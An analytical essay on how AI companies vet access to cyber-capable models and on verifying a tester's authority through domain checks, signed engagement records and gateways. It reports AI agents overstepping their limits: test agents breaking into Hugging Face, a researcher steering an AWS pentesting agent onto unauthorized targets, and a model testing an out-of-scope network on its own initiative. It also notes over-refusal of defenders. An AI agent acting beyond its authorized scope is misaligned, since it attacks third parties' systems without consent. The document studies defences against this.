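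An established testing firm needs only one piece of evidence in its own name, such as an accreditation from CREST or another body that certifies testing firms, or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability listed in the public CVE catalog. A smaller firm without such evidence must provide four items: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, at least two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted work order, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

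Approval covers internal use, meaning work on the customer's own systems and its own bug bounty research. A penetration testing firm therefore needs a further approval to use the program for clients. The firm registers the work as a managed service, explains who operates the model, and names a company officer who signs off. Its clients may receive finished reports but may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week. If Anthropic met both its targets, a new firm would wait about three weeks before its first client job, but Anthropic is currently missing its target for Red Team Access.

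Customers must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. Anthropic plans to let some other organizations store the data in cloud systems they control.

### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed requests for advanced attacks, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which comes with Red, completed 95.0%. Blue switched off the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's training still led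 it to refuse nearly all of these requests.

Blue has since fallen further behind. By late November, OpenAI offered reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol only through Red. Blue users get reduced refusals on the older GPT-6 Astra only if their organization also has Red approval. Otherwise, they get the model's standard safeguards.

Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. They go through an identity check and need a hardware security key, a small physical device that holds a secret for logging in. OpenAI moved the deadline for existing members to start using one from September 1 to October 1. OpenAI says that when a member registers a key, the device sends signed information about its model, which lets the company reject passkeys saved on a phone or in a password manager.

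OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a separate process for companies. Persona, an identity verification company, checks that the business is what it claims to be, and OpenAI then reviews its eligibility. Red customers must make their staff log in through their employer's single sign-on system. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval, and by default its API accepts requests only from network addresses on an agreed list. The list does not limit which systems the customer's agent can attack.

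Approval takes effect only after an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular employees or projects. In the Codex app, users must then switch it on themselves before making a request, or they get the standard safeguards. API customers using OpenAI's newer models likewise select a tier in the request.

The participants' contract appears in English, under the program's old name, on the Telugu edition of OpenAI's application page for organizations. The customer warrants that everything in the application is true and must tell OpenAI about any material change. It agrees to use the program only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes", and only through its own staff. If someone uses its approved credentials in breach of these terms and a third party makes OpenAI pay for the damage, the customer must reimburse OpenAI, without the usual limits on the customer's liability.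 The only exception is for government bodies that the law prevents from agreeing to this.

### What the companies check

Many of the requirements are attestations, formal statements that make the signer responsible but nobody has checked. The table separates these from requirements that the companies verify with documents, public records or software.

| Subject | Checked | Only attested |
|---|---|---|
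| Person | Government ID, sometimes with a live selfie at Anthropic | What the person intends to use the model for |
| Company | Legal identity and business registration | The security work it does, and the signer's authority to act for it |
| Professional credentials | Certifications, accreditations, public listings and credits for finding flaws | Size of the testing team |
| Account and device | OpenAI: hardware keys, single sign-on, network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic: expiry or removal of API keys | Anthropic: background checks, organization-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections |
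| Permission for each target | Nothing | Anthropic: in-house and government red teams confirm prior authorization. OpenAI: customers promise to do only authorized work |

Redacted test reports fall in between. Anthropic can judge whether a professional wrote one, but with the client's name blacked out, it would struggle to confirm that the test took place.

Anthropic can use software to enforce some of what organizations attest to. It asks them to attest that they replace their API keys at least every seven days, and its console keeps Defense Access inactive in any workspace whose keys don't expire within that time. Anthropic can't enforce background checks this way.

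Specialized Access comes closest to checking permission, because applicants must show that they are authorized to test the type of system they work on. However, a company could show that it tests power grids without showing that the next grid operator it plans to test has hired it.

Anthropic's list of evidence also requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone authorizes each test in advance, but oddly doesn't require this of testing firms, whose business is attacking other people's systems. Anthropic's usage policy still requires these firms to have the owner's permission, and Anthropic defines a managed service as work on systems that the client owns or operates. But a firm registers each service it offers, not each client, so Anthropic has no occasion to ask who owns a given target.

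A confirmation would not have helped in Iowa either, because everyone involved could have sincerely confirmed prior authorization and still been wrong about the county's building. Someone applying to Daybreak for a company declares that they have the authority to sign for it. That authority also has no bearing on whether the company may attack anyone else's systems.

Anthropic runs one automated test of control. Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider must run a command that proves they administer the cloud account where Claude runs. The test doesn't establish who controls the target.

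### What a signed promise gains

These programs change the mix of users making requests, even without checking whether each user has permission to attack the target. In the earlier calculation, 200 of 10,000 users were attackers, or one for every 49 honest users. The model had to refuse requests to take over a hospital's live network because the harm from helping one attacker was 500 times the benefit of helping one honest user.

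Now suppose that all 10,000 apply to a verified access program, and that its checks put off or reject 90% of the attackers and 20% of the honest users. These figures are invented too. The program admits 20 attackers and 7,840 honest users:

7,840 / 20 = 392 honest users for each attacker

That is still below 500, so the model should refuse to take over the hospital's network. If the checks stopped 95% of attackers instead, there would be 784 honest users for each attacker who got through, and helping would be worthwhile. Under the earlier assumptions, a bare claim of permission raised the ratio only to 98. A decent identity check can therefore justify help that a bare claim could not, and a small improvement in the check can change whether the model should help.

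In one respect, the calculation overstates how much the checks reduce harm, because the attackers who pass won't be typical. They will tend to be patient and have money or real credentials, and they could do more harm than the ones who gave up.

Verification also gives Anthropic and OpenAI someone to hold responsible. Both can ban a customer, and a testing firm that has built its business around one of their models has much more to lose from a ban than a criminal with a disposable account. Someone who has used their own passport can't easily return under another name. A signed promise shows more clearly than a remark in a chat that the customer knew they needed permission.

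The OpenAI indemnity makes the customer cover what OpenAI has to pay to others, but it gives the owner of an attacked server no new right to payment from the customer. The owner does benefit from knowing whom to sue if OpenAI or a court discloses the customer's name.

Stored conversations let investigators see what the agent did and compare it with the customer's contract. They can also clear a tester whom a client wrongly accuses. By default, Anthropic requires that people be able to review warnings from its automated systems. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't support this yet, so most Bedrock customers can't join the program. OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak approval. Customers who use GPT-6 Cyber through the API without data retention generally have to set up Private Safety Processing.

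### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

An approved account is worth stealing. A thief using an account with Red could complete 95% of the advanced attacks in OpenAI's August test, compared with 1.5% using an ordinary account. The criminals Okta describes in the resale market would presumably charge more for an approved account.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes the identity check, which connects a real person to the account when they apply, from the hardware key, which protects the account each time they log in. Because the secret never leaves the key, a thief can't capture it with a fake login page or copy it to another machine. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* argues that the rule will disrupt criminals who create and resell accounts. Yubico sells these keys, but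 its argument is sound because a criminal would have to steal or ship a physical object for each account.

A hardware key protects only the login. An intruder who controls the user's computer can wait until the user has logged in and then send requests from the same machine.

Software that uses a model through an API can't touch a physical key, so it needs another kind of protection. The criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's API key for about three weeks. If the key had expired after seven days, they would have lost access at least two weeks sooner, unless they could steal its replacement. Anthropic doesn't allow API keys in its console for Red Team and Specialized Access, and it will extend that rule to Defense Access on December 15, 2026. It recommends that the customer's software instead prove its identity and receive short-lived credentials.

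OpenAI's address list for GPT-6 Cyber would also prevent a thief from using a stolen key from their own computer. It would help less against a thief who had already broken into the customer's network, as ShinyHunters-style attackers often have when they find a key.

Insiders are harder to stop because they pass the checks without faking anything. One of the undergraduates in the spying operation described earlier was interviewing for a job at a security company. If that company had Red Team Access and had hired him, he could have been one of its 75 approved users. A background check might have found nothing, and Anthropic would have known only that the company had attested to doing one.

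The user limits reduce the number of people who could misuse the strongest tiers, and Anthropic lets customers add only members of the team named in their application. OpenAI's per-request switch does little against an insider, who can turn it on. But it keeps the standard safeguards in place for the rest of an employee's work, which helps if a malicious web page or file hijacks an agent doing an unrelated task.

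Customers carry much of this risk. Under OpenAI's contract, the customer "is responsible for all activities that occur using the Approved Access Credentials", and the indemnity covers any use that breaks the terms. Read literally, that includes use by a thief. The customer therefore has a strong reason to guard its accounts and to report a theft quickly, as the contract also requires.

The customer is also responsible if an agent goes outside its scope without anyone's permission. In August, a month after its own test agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from "misalignment" as well as misuse. It recommends that customers run agents in isolation and specify which systems the agents may access. It strongly encourages, but does not require, Codex users to turn on a mode that reviews risky actions before they run.

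### Individuals and small firms

Neither company lets individuals apply for the tier that covers penetration testing. In August, OpenAI described both Blue and Red as open to approved individuals, but by November it accepted only organizations for Red, though some individuals have access as exceptions. This restriction is in tension with OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which argued that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

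Organizations do offer more protection. They usually have more money to pay for damage, and colleagues may notice if an employee misuses the model. They can also run agents on machines and networks that somebody else manages. An independent researcher working at home has none of this, although a passport arguably identifies who is responsible better than an obscure company's registration does.

The rule is hardest to defend when applied to bug bounty hunters. They often work alone, but their permission is the easiest to confirm because the owner has published it. Under the current rules, a researcher who can point to an owner's public invitation may be refused an exploit that a large firm can get even though nobody has checked its clients.

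Anthropic has reduced this problem more than OpenAI has. Anthropic's Defense Access is open to bounty hunters, includes Mythos models, and covers confirming that a flaw is real. An individual with Blue cannot get reduced refusals on OpenAI's newest models.

Small firms face more paperwork than large ones. Under Anthropic's rules, a well-known testing company can qualify with a single accreditation, while a new one has to collect four kinds of evidence. A consultant who works alone can't satisfy the requirement for two certified testers. Firms must also attest to background checks, managed devices and network controls, which take about as much effort to set up for five people as for fifty.

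OpenAI's terms make client work even harder. Daybreak customers may test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization, but the onboarding guide rules out "externally offered security services", which seems to include penetration tests for paying clients. OpenAI directs companies that do such work to its partner program. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the first partners included Accenture, IBM, KPMG and PwC, along with specialists such as NCC Group and SpecterOps. OpenAI planned to add more, but a five-person firm would be unusual among these partners.

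The uncapped indemnity is also harder on a small firm. If a firm's agent strayed onto a payment processor's server, as in the online shop example, and the processor sued OpenAI and won, OpenAI could make the firm pay. A large consultancy could probably absorb the cost, but a small firm might close.

Demanding more from unknown firms makes sense, because a criminal can register a company in a day, but a year-old registration and a client reference take longer to fake. Anthropic gives applicants who qualify only for a lower tier that access while it considers the rest of their application. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidized access to nonprofits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure organizations, though the subsidy doesn't make it easier for them to qualify.

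Both companies also supply their models through other firms' security products. Anthropic argues that direct access to a model carries the most risk, and that a customer who receives only a patch or an alert can do much less damage. A small hospital can therefore benefit from a Mythos model without passing any checks itself. A small testing firm gains less, because the firms selling those products may be its competitors.

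### OpenAI's verification error

OpenAI found what it calls a technical issue in its verification process, corrected it, and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologized and wrote, "This was our error". It told those users to apply again under the current requirements but didn't guarantee that they would regain access.

OpenAI doesn't explain in its notice what went wrong or how many accounts were affected. The error may have let in people who hadn't properly proved their identity, in which case withdrawing their access was right. But the withdrawal probably also cut off honest users who had done everything OpenAI asked, possibly in the middle of an incident. Support staff can't override a failed verification or give details about the checks behind it, so a wrongly rejected user can do little except try again if the system allows it.

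Errors like this are inevitable in a program with many members, so the important question is how often they happen. The companies have published very little that would help answer it. OpenAI said in April that it was expanding to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Project Glasswing's two announced groups total about 200 organizations, and CyberScoop reported that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time the second group joined. The number of flaws found is good evidence of what defenders can do with access, but it doesn't show how well they were chosen.

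The two programs' public terms and announcements give no totals for applications, rejections or removals for misuse. They also don't report how often the safeguards block legitimate work by approved customers, although both companies warn that this still happens. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates, without giving a number. The completion rates from OpenAI's August test come from the company's own set of requests and don't measure what customers experience.

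The most useful figure would be the share of approved accounts that a company later removed for misuse, compared with the share for ordinary accounts that do security work. The comparison would miss attackers who were never caught, but it would give some idea of whether the checks stop closer to 90% of attackers or 50%.

### Who counts as a defender

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described these programs as a new center of power. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete on access to models. A firm that can't get into either program may lose clients to one that can. The AI companies that decide who gets in also sell their own security products.

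Besides honesty and skill, Anthropic considers the legal environment an organization works in, including the risk that someone could force the organization to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are reasonable concerns, since a government could use a penetration testing model to attack other countries. But the criteria allow Anthropic to turn away an honest firm because of its country or clients. Daybreak isn't available in every region either.

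For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organization in collaboration with the US government. A power company outside the United States that wants to test its own grid with this access therefore needs the US government's cooperation. Members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without a new approval for current models. The White House also intervened suddenly on June 12, when it ordered that no foreign national use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone, including vetted customers, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported.

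One argument for involving a government in this tier is that Anthropic can't easily tell whether a stranger who asks to attack an interbank transfer system has a legitimate reason, and US agencies may know more about who does that work. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and abroad. OpenAI has tried to spread its arrangements more widely, and by June it had set up partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union institutions.

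The kingmaker objection is weaker where the companies rely on other people's judgment. Anthropic accepts a listing under CHECK, the UK government's scheme for approving penetration testers, and accreditations from industry bodies that long predate these models. A firm with one of these can point to a public record, and Anthropic would have to explain why that record wasn't good enough. Applicants without one depend much more on the company's discretion. Under Anthropic's terms, they can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

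## Proof of control over the target

OpenAI and Anthropic accept a customer's statement that a target's owner has agreed to a test, but some companies that sell testing agents require proof that the customer controls the target. Before the agent attacks a website, the customer must make a small change to the site or its domain that an outsider couldn't make. This stops a stranger from aiming the agent at a bank just by claiming to work there. It doesn't show that whoever made the change had the right to permit an attack.

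### How testing agents check a domain

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers a testing agent called AWS Security Agent. According to AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing*, the agent tests only domains that the customer has verified. For a public website, verification takes four steps:

1. The customer enters the domain, and AWS generates a token, a unique string of characters.
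2. The customer publishes the token, either in the domain's public DNS records or in a file at an agreed address on the web server.
3. AWS looks up the record or fetches the file and compares the token with the one it issued.
4. If the two match, AWS marks the domain as verified, and the customer can start a test.

The customer can also list outside services, such as a login provider or payment company, that the agent may visit but not attack. AWS says its network blocks requests to any address not on one of these lists, and that it stops all of an account's running tests if it detects an attempt to attack a third party. In the earlier online shop example, this should keep the agent off the payment processor's server.

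The restrictions have failed at least once. *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, reports that a researcher got the agent to test websites the user didn't control. IANS recommends enforcing scope and authorization outside the model.

Customers who have permission but can't complete the check may ask AWS to verify the domain manually by explaining why they are authorized. AWS is then relying on the customer's claim of authorization again, although its staff can at least question it. Manual verification could suit a no-notice red team exercise, because DNS records are public and the people monitoring the network might spot a new one.

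The security company Pensar uses the same two methods. Its *Verifying Domains* tells customers that verification proves control and "authorizes Pensar to perform security testing". The claim about authorization goes too far, because someone can control a domain without having the right to approve an attack on it. Aikido, a competitor, is more careful. Its *Domain verification* says its methods prove control over a domain's DNS or hosting. AWS calls its check proof of ownership, but its *Create a penetration test* separately tells customers to confirm that they have authorization.

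Approval should also expire, since companies sell domains and change contractors. AWS's *TargetDomain*, which lists the data AWS keeps on each domain, includes the verification date but no expiration date. Pensar's token for a domain never changes, and the company recommends leaving it in place permanently. If a contractor's work ended in March and nobody deleted its token, the token could still be there in December. If each test required a new token, someone at the client would have to add one each time.

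Snyk's website scanner allows only quick, superficial scans until the customer verifies the domain. AI agents could follow a similar rule when they inspect a target to decide whether to help, as Jones and colleagues propose.

### The same check for web certificates

Certificate authorities adopted this method well before AI agents existed. They issue the certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the right website, so they need to know that an applicant controls the domain. *RFC 8555* (Barnes, 2019) describes ACME, a standard that automates the process and has applicants publish a value in a DNS record or a file on their website.

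An ACME token contains at least 128 bits of randomness, so an attacker can't arrange to receive a token that the domain's owner has already answered. The applicant combines the token with a fingerprint of their own cryptographic key:

answer = token + "." + fingerprint of the applicant's key

For the web check, the applicant publishes this answer in the file. For the DNS check, they publish a hash, a short code computed from the answer.

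The fingerprint protects against an impostor who requests a certificate for someone else's domain and passes the token to the real owner. The owner's answer contains the owner's fingerprint, so it doesn't work for the impostor's account. The plain tokens that AWS and Pensar have customers copy lack this protection. If an employee publishes a token without knowing whose account it came from, that account gets the approval.

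Attackers have also fooled certificate authorities by rerouting internet traffic so that the authorities' lookups reached the wrong server. They then obtained certificates for other people's domains and impersonated the websites. These diversions often affect only part of the internet, so certificate authorities and browser makers agreed in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) to require checks from several locations.

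The CA/Browser Forum (2026) requires at least four remote locations besides the main one, and will require five from December 15. The remote locations must be at least 500 kilometers apart, and only one may fail to confirm the result. An attacker therefore has to produce a false result at the main location and at three of the four remote ones, or four of five after the change.

An attacker who diverts a site's traffic could fool a testing service that checks control from only one network location. If the service's approvals never expired, diverting traffic for a minute could give the attacker permanent permission to attack the real site. Certificate authorities can rely on a completed check only for a limited period.

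### Control is not consent

Control of the domain is nearly all that matters for a basic certificate, because the certificate only connects a key to whoever runs the site. A penetration test also needs the owner's consent.

A successful check proves that someone who could change the domain's records, or the files on its web server, took part. That person might be the head of security, a junior developer, or an outside web designer. Barnes warns that if an owner has outsourced its DNS or website, nothing can prevent the hosting provider from tampering with the check.

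An intruder who has already hacked a web server could also pass a file check, although AWS argues that only owners and authorized administrators can add the file. The hacker who asked Gemini about a compromised system might have been able to pass such a check on it. A DNS check is usually harder for an intruder to pass, because companies often manage their DNS records through a different account.

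Showing control over a target also doesn't establish who may give permission to test it. Iowa's court staff could have taped a token inside the courthouse door to prove they had access, but the sheriff would still have objected that the building belonged to the county.

Certificate authorities check whether a person may act for an organization separately from whether that person controls the domain. When a certificate will name an organization, the certificate authority must confirm the request using contact details verified through a source other than the person applying. It may call the organization's main office or IT department. The organization can also list in writing who may request certificates, and the certificate authority must then refuse requests from anyone else. A testing service could similarly call the client's security department before the first attack. This would take longer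 than a DNS lookup, but it would be much better evidence of consent.

Even without a call, proof of control should exclude far more attackers than an identity check does. In the earlier example, an identity check left 392 honest users for each attacker, short of the 500 needed to justify helping with an attack on a hospital's network. Suppose that the same 7,840 honest users can also prove control of their targets, but that only one of the original 200 attackers can:

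7,840 / 1 = 7,840 honest users for each attacker

Even if ten attackers could pass, the ratio would be 784 to one, which would still justify helping. These numbers are invented, but a large difference is reasonable to expect because most attackers don't control their target at the start, which is why they want the agent's help.

### Whether the hosting company agrees

Many websites run on a cloud provider's computers, so a test may need the provider's agreement as well as the customer's. AWS used to require customers to ask permission, because tests often look the same as real attacks. The large providers now mostly give permission in advance through public rules. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* lets customers test their own infrastructure without approval on a list of approved services. Microsoft stopped requiring approval for tests on its Azure cloud in June 2017. Google's *Cloud Security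 FAQ* requires no notice as long as a test affects only the customer's own projects.

These permissions have limits that a domain check can't detect. AWS's *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer* forbids customers from penetration testing Connect Customer, a service for running contact centers. A company that uses the service therefore can't authorize a test of it, even if the company proves control of its own domain. Microsoft forbids testers from using other people's passwords and keys, even ones that have leaked publicly, so an agent that finds a supplier's password on a client's server must not use it.

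Microsoft requires outside testers to have explicit written authorization from the owner of the resources, and it won't grant this on a customer's behalf. A random string in a DNS record probably doesn't count, since it doesn't mention a test. Microsoft may interrupt a test that its abuse detection flags, and the tester will need the written authorization to explain the activity.

An agent could read the provider's policy for itself, but policies aren't always clear. On its page for China, Azure tells customers they don't need its approval before testing, then tells them to request approval at least seven days ahead.

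### Targets that the check doesn't suit

Companies often give a supplier's software an address under their own domain. For example, a retailer's help desk might run on a supplier's servers at help.example.com. If the retailer verifies example.com, AWS Security Agent treats every subdomain as verified, so the help desk becomes a permitted target unless the retailer excludes it. Checking for a file on each subdomain would be safer, because the retailer might not be able to add one to the supplier's server. But some suppliers let customers upload files, so this check wouldn't be conclusive. Pensar accepts a file as proof of control from customers whose apps run at a hosting platform's address, even though those customers don't control the platform itself.

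Most machines on an internal network have no public name. For these, AWS checks only that the machine's name leads to a private address, which any organization can reuse internally. This shows that the target isn't directly on the public internet, but not who owns it. The agent's location is better evidence, because it runs inside a private network that the customer selects from its own cloud account. But that network may also connect to a supplier's or partner's systems, and a red team that gets in will look for those connections.

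A bare IP address has no ordinary domain record to change, so certificate authorities can check a file served from the address or a record in reverse DNS, which maps addresses back to names. By March 2027, they must stop relying on phone calls and emails to the address's registered contact. Cloud providers reassign addresses between customers, so a check of a bare address should expire quickly.

Devices such as routers and insulin pumps may have neither a domain nor a public address. A tester could prove possession by changing a setting on the device, but that wouldn't prove control over the manufacturer's online service the device connects to.

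The method suits bug bounties worst, because a researcher can have public permission to test amazon.com and still be unable to add a record to it. The owner has already done the equivalent by publishing a policy on its website, which normally only someone who controls the site can do. An agent that relied on the policy would need to read it closely, since AWS invites research on its own services but excludes its customers' sites, which run on the same infrastructure. For private tests, the owner could state its consent in a signed record.

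### Why general-purpose models don't require it

AWS can insist on proof because its customers have to name a target and its agent's traffic passes through a network that AWS controls. Developers of general-purpose models often have neither advantage. A user may paste in a few files for a code scan, and those files don't belong to any domain. Another user may ask for an exploit for a particular version of a mail server that thousands of organizations may run. Proving control of one of those servers wouldn't show where the user planned to use the exploit.

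An agent on the user's own computer attacks a particular machine over a connection the user controls. The user can decide which machine a hostname leads to, so verifying the hostname doesn't guarantee that the agent will attack the machine that was verified. Requiring proof of control for every target would also block people who practice on spare machines at home or hunt for bug bounties, and attackers could still switch to an open-weight model.

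Developers could require proof only when they host the agent and it is about to attack a public address. This rule would have hindered the Mexican hacker, who presumably couldn't have added a record to the tax authority's domain before breaking in. But the hacker could have avoided it by running the agent locally, unless the developer offered its strongest hacking abilities only through hosted agents. Many legitimate testers would dislike that restriction, because they work on internal networks or have promised clients not to send data elsewhere.

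The verified access programs are a more promising place to start. Anthropic or OpenAI could ask approved testing firms to have each client publish a token before a job that involves the client's public websites. This would make it much harder for a firm with genuine credentials to attack a company that had never hired it. According to Pensar, a new DNS record usually takes effect within half an hour, but in rare cases it can take two days. Even two days is short compared with the wait for Red Team Access.

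## Signed engagement records and scoped credentials

An engagement record would be a file, signed by the owner and checkable by software, that includes details a domain check doesn't record: the test's dates, the permitted techniques and the name of whoever agreed to them. Most of the parts needed to build one already exist. The closest thing to a finished version is an open-source testing agent, but its developer found that it would still scan a target outside its signed permission.

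### Delegating authority to an agent

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) starts with everyday tasks such as booking a holiday, for which an agent may have to read the user's calendar and pay for a flight. If the user pasted a card number into the agent's instructions, only the agent's good behavior would limit what it spent. The paper instead proposes that the user sign a statement of what the agent may do, which the airline's website could check.

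The design uses three tokens. An ID token identifies the user, as it already does when people log in to one website with an account from another. An agent-ID token describes the agent. The user signs a delegation token, which contains hashes of the other two tokens, limits on what the agent may do, and an expiry time. A website that receives all three can confirm which user authorized which agent. The design extends OpenID Connect, a common login protocol, and OAuth 2.0, which lets an app use part of someone's account without their password.

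In a penetration test, the tester's side has to check the token before each action reaches the target. The target can't check it before letting the agent in, the way the airline's website does before selling a ticket, because a real intruder wouldn't have a token. In a no-notice exercise, the people defending the target shouldn't even know that a token exists.

### Signatures, credentials and detailed permissions

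A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from a document using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the value, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed. A digital signature copied from one authorization letter to a different one is therefore invalid, whereas a forger could copy a handwritten signature without such a check exposing it. The signature proves that someone with the private key signed the document, but not that this person had the right to sign it.

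Verifiable Credentials, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), are a common format for signed claims about a person, company or agent. An accreditation body could issue one to a testing firm, and a retailer could issue one confirming that its head of security may approve tests. Selective disclosure lets the holder reveal only the claims a check requires. South and colleagues warn that these credentials need extra work to match OpenID Connect's existing support for renewal and revocation, and they suggest combining the two.

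OAuth permissions have traditionally been short labels, such as "payments". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, added a field called `authorization_details`, in which an app can ask for something as narrow as one payment of a stated amount to a named recipient. A request for permission to run a penetration test might look like this:

```
"authorization_details": [{
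  "type": "penetration_test",
  "locations": ["https://shop.example.com"],
  "actions": ["scan", "exploit"],
  "ends": "2027-01-15"
}]
```

The "penetration_test" type is made up. Each service defines its own types, and Zehavi (2026) points out in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* that the standard gives software no way to look up what a type requires. Two testing firms could therefore describe the same permission differently, and neither firm's software could read the other's description. A shared template would help. In April, a contributor called Hinotoi-agent (2026) added an optional template for machine-readable rules of engagement to an OWASP standard.

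### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces an access token whose holder can add restrictions on its use without contacting the service that issued it, but can't remove existing ones.

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a keyed hash, which turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the code for a new message, and nobody can work out the key from the code. Suppose a service with a secret key K issues a token for testing a shop until 5 p.m.:

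s₀ = HMAC(K, token number)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "target = shop.example.com")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "expires 5 p.m.")

Each result becomes the key for the next step. The testing firm receives the token number, the two restrictions in plain text, and only the last result, s₂, which acts as the token's signature. If the firm wants one of its agents to look at pages without changing anything, it computes

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "read only")

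and gives the agent all three restrictions with s₃ in place of s₂. When the agent uses the token, the service starts from K, repeats the steps and compares its final result with s₃. It also checks that the request meets every restriction.

If the agent deleted "read only" from the list, it would need s₂ as the matching signature. It has only s₃, which was produced using s₂ as the key, so it would have to break HMAC to recover s₂. Deleting the target restriction is no easier, because the agent would have to rebuild the chain from s₀, which it never had. The agent can add "target = anything", but this has no effect because the original target restriction still applies.

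The firm still has s₂, however, so an agent that found the broader token in the firm's files could use that instead. Anyone who stole a macaroon could also use it. To limit this, the issuer can add a restriction that requires fresh proof from another service, for example that the client hasn't called off the test.

Another drawback is that checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone who knows K can also create a macaroon with no restrictions. A retailer therefore couldn't safely give K to an AI developer just to let the developer check permissions. It makes more sense for the owner to sign the main record digitally, so that anyone can check it, and for the software that controls the agent to issue macaroons for individual jobs. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a formal standard among the reasons not to use macaroons.

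### An illustrative engagement

The example below is invented, but its parts come from published designs. The retailer from the earlier example hires a firm to test its online shop, and its head of security signs this record with the company's private key:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | A number the retailer has never used before |
| Owner | The retailer and its public key |
| Tester | The testing firm and its public key |
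| Targets | shop.example.com and api.example.com |
| Techniques | Finding and exploiting web flaws, without deleting data or disrupting service |
| Dates | January 11 to 15, 2027 |
| Limit | 10,000 requests |
| Reports | Only to the retailer's security team |
| Revocation | A web address that lists canceled records |

All the agent's traffic passes through a gateway, a separate program that the retailer or a company it trusts runs. At the start, the gateway sends the firm a random number to sign with the firm's private key, so a thief who has only copied the record can't use it. Before each action, it applies a rule much like the one that dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, sets out for testing agents:

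allow = valid signature AND right tester AND within dates AND not revoked AND permitted target AND permitted technique AND under the limit

If any part is false, the gateway refuses.

On Tuesday the agent asks to test the shop's search page for a flaw that would expose the customer database. The request meets every condition in the rule, so the gateway sends it.

Later that morning, the shop's checkout page redirects the agent to a server at the payment processor. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) works through a similar case, in which the agent may request the client's own page but may not follow the redirect. The gateway refuses for the same reason whether the agent misunderstood its scope or hidden text on a web page tricked it.

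On Wednesday at 2 p.m. the shop slows down, and the retailer cancels the record in case the test is responsible. The gateway checks the list of canceled records before every action, so it refuses the next one. A cheaper design would check the list only when it issued the agent a reusable token. If the agent took three actions a second, the number that could still get through after the cancellation would depend on how long each token lasted:

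30-second token: 3 × 30 = 90 actions

One-hour token: 3 × 3,600 = 10,800 actions

ROE Gate, an existing gateway for security agents, uses tokens that expire after 30 seconds and work only once. Even immediate revocation doesn't undo earlier actions, so the firm would still have to remove any program its agent had left running on the shop's server.

The gateway's log now includes these entries:

| Time | Requested action | Result |
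|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10:14 | Test the search page on shop.example.com | Allowed |
| Tuesday, 10:52 | Follow a redirect to the payment processor | Refused, target not in record |
| Wednesday, 14:01 | Test the login page on shop.example.com | Refused, record canceled at 14:00 |

The gateway computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If the firm later deleted the 10:52 entry to hide its agent's mistake, the hashes after it would no longer match. Someone who controlled the whole log could recompute them all, so the gateway should regularly send the latest hash to the retailer or another outsider. Dos Santos recommends this, but his software doesn't yet include it.

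This arrangement keeps an honest firm's agent within its scope, but a criminal running an agent on their own computer wouldn't install the gateway. The record would hinder criminals only if the model's developer required a valid one before letting the model attack anything, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires this.

### The model, the gateway and the network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a test on a university's network in which the agents' instructions listed the permitted addresses and prohibited touching any others.

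Models don't reliably follow such instructions. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of human testers working with AI models, describes a model that had permission to check two internal networks, found a third and tested it too. In another session, the model suggested attacking an out-of-scope network as one of several options, and the tester chose it. The model then noticed that the network was outside the original scope but continued because it treated the tester's choice as permission. The test agents in July also left their scope, but in this session a person helped, probably without realizing it.

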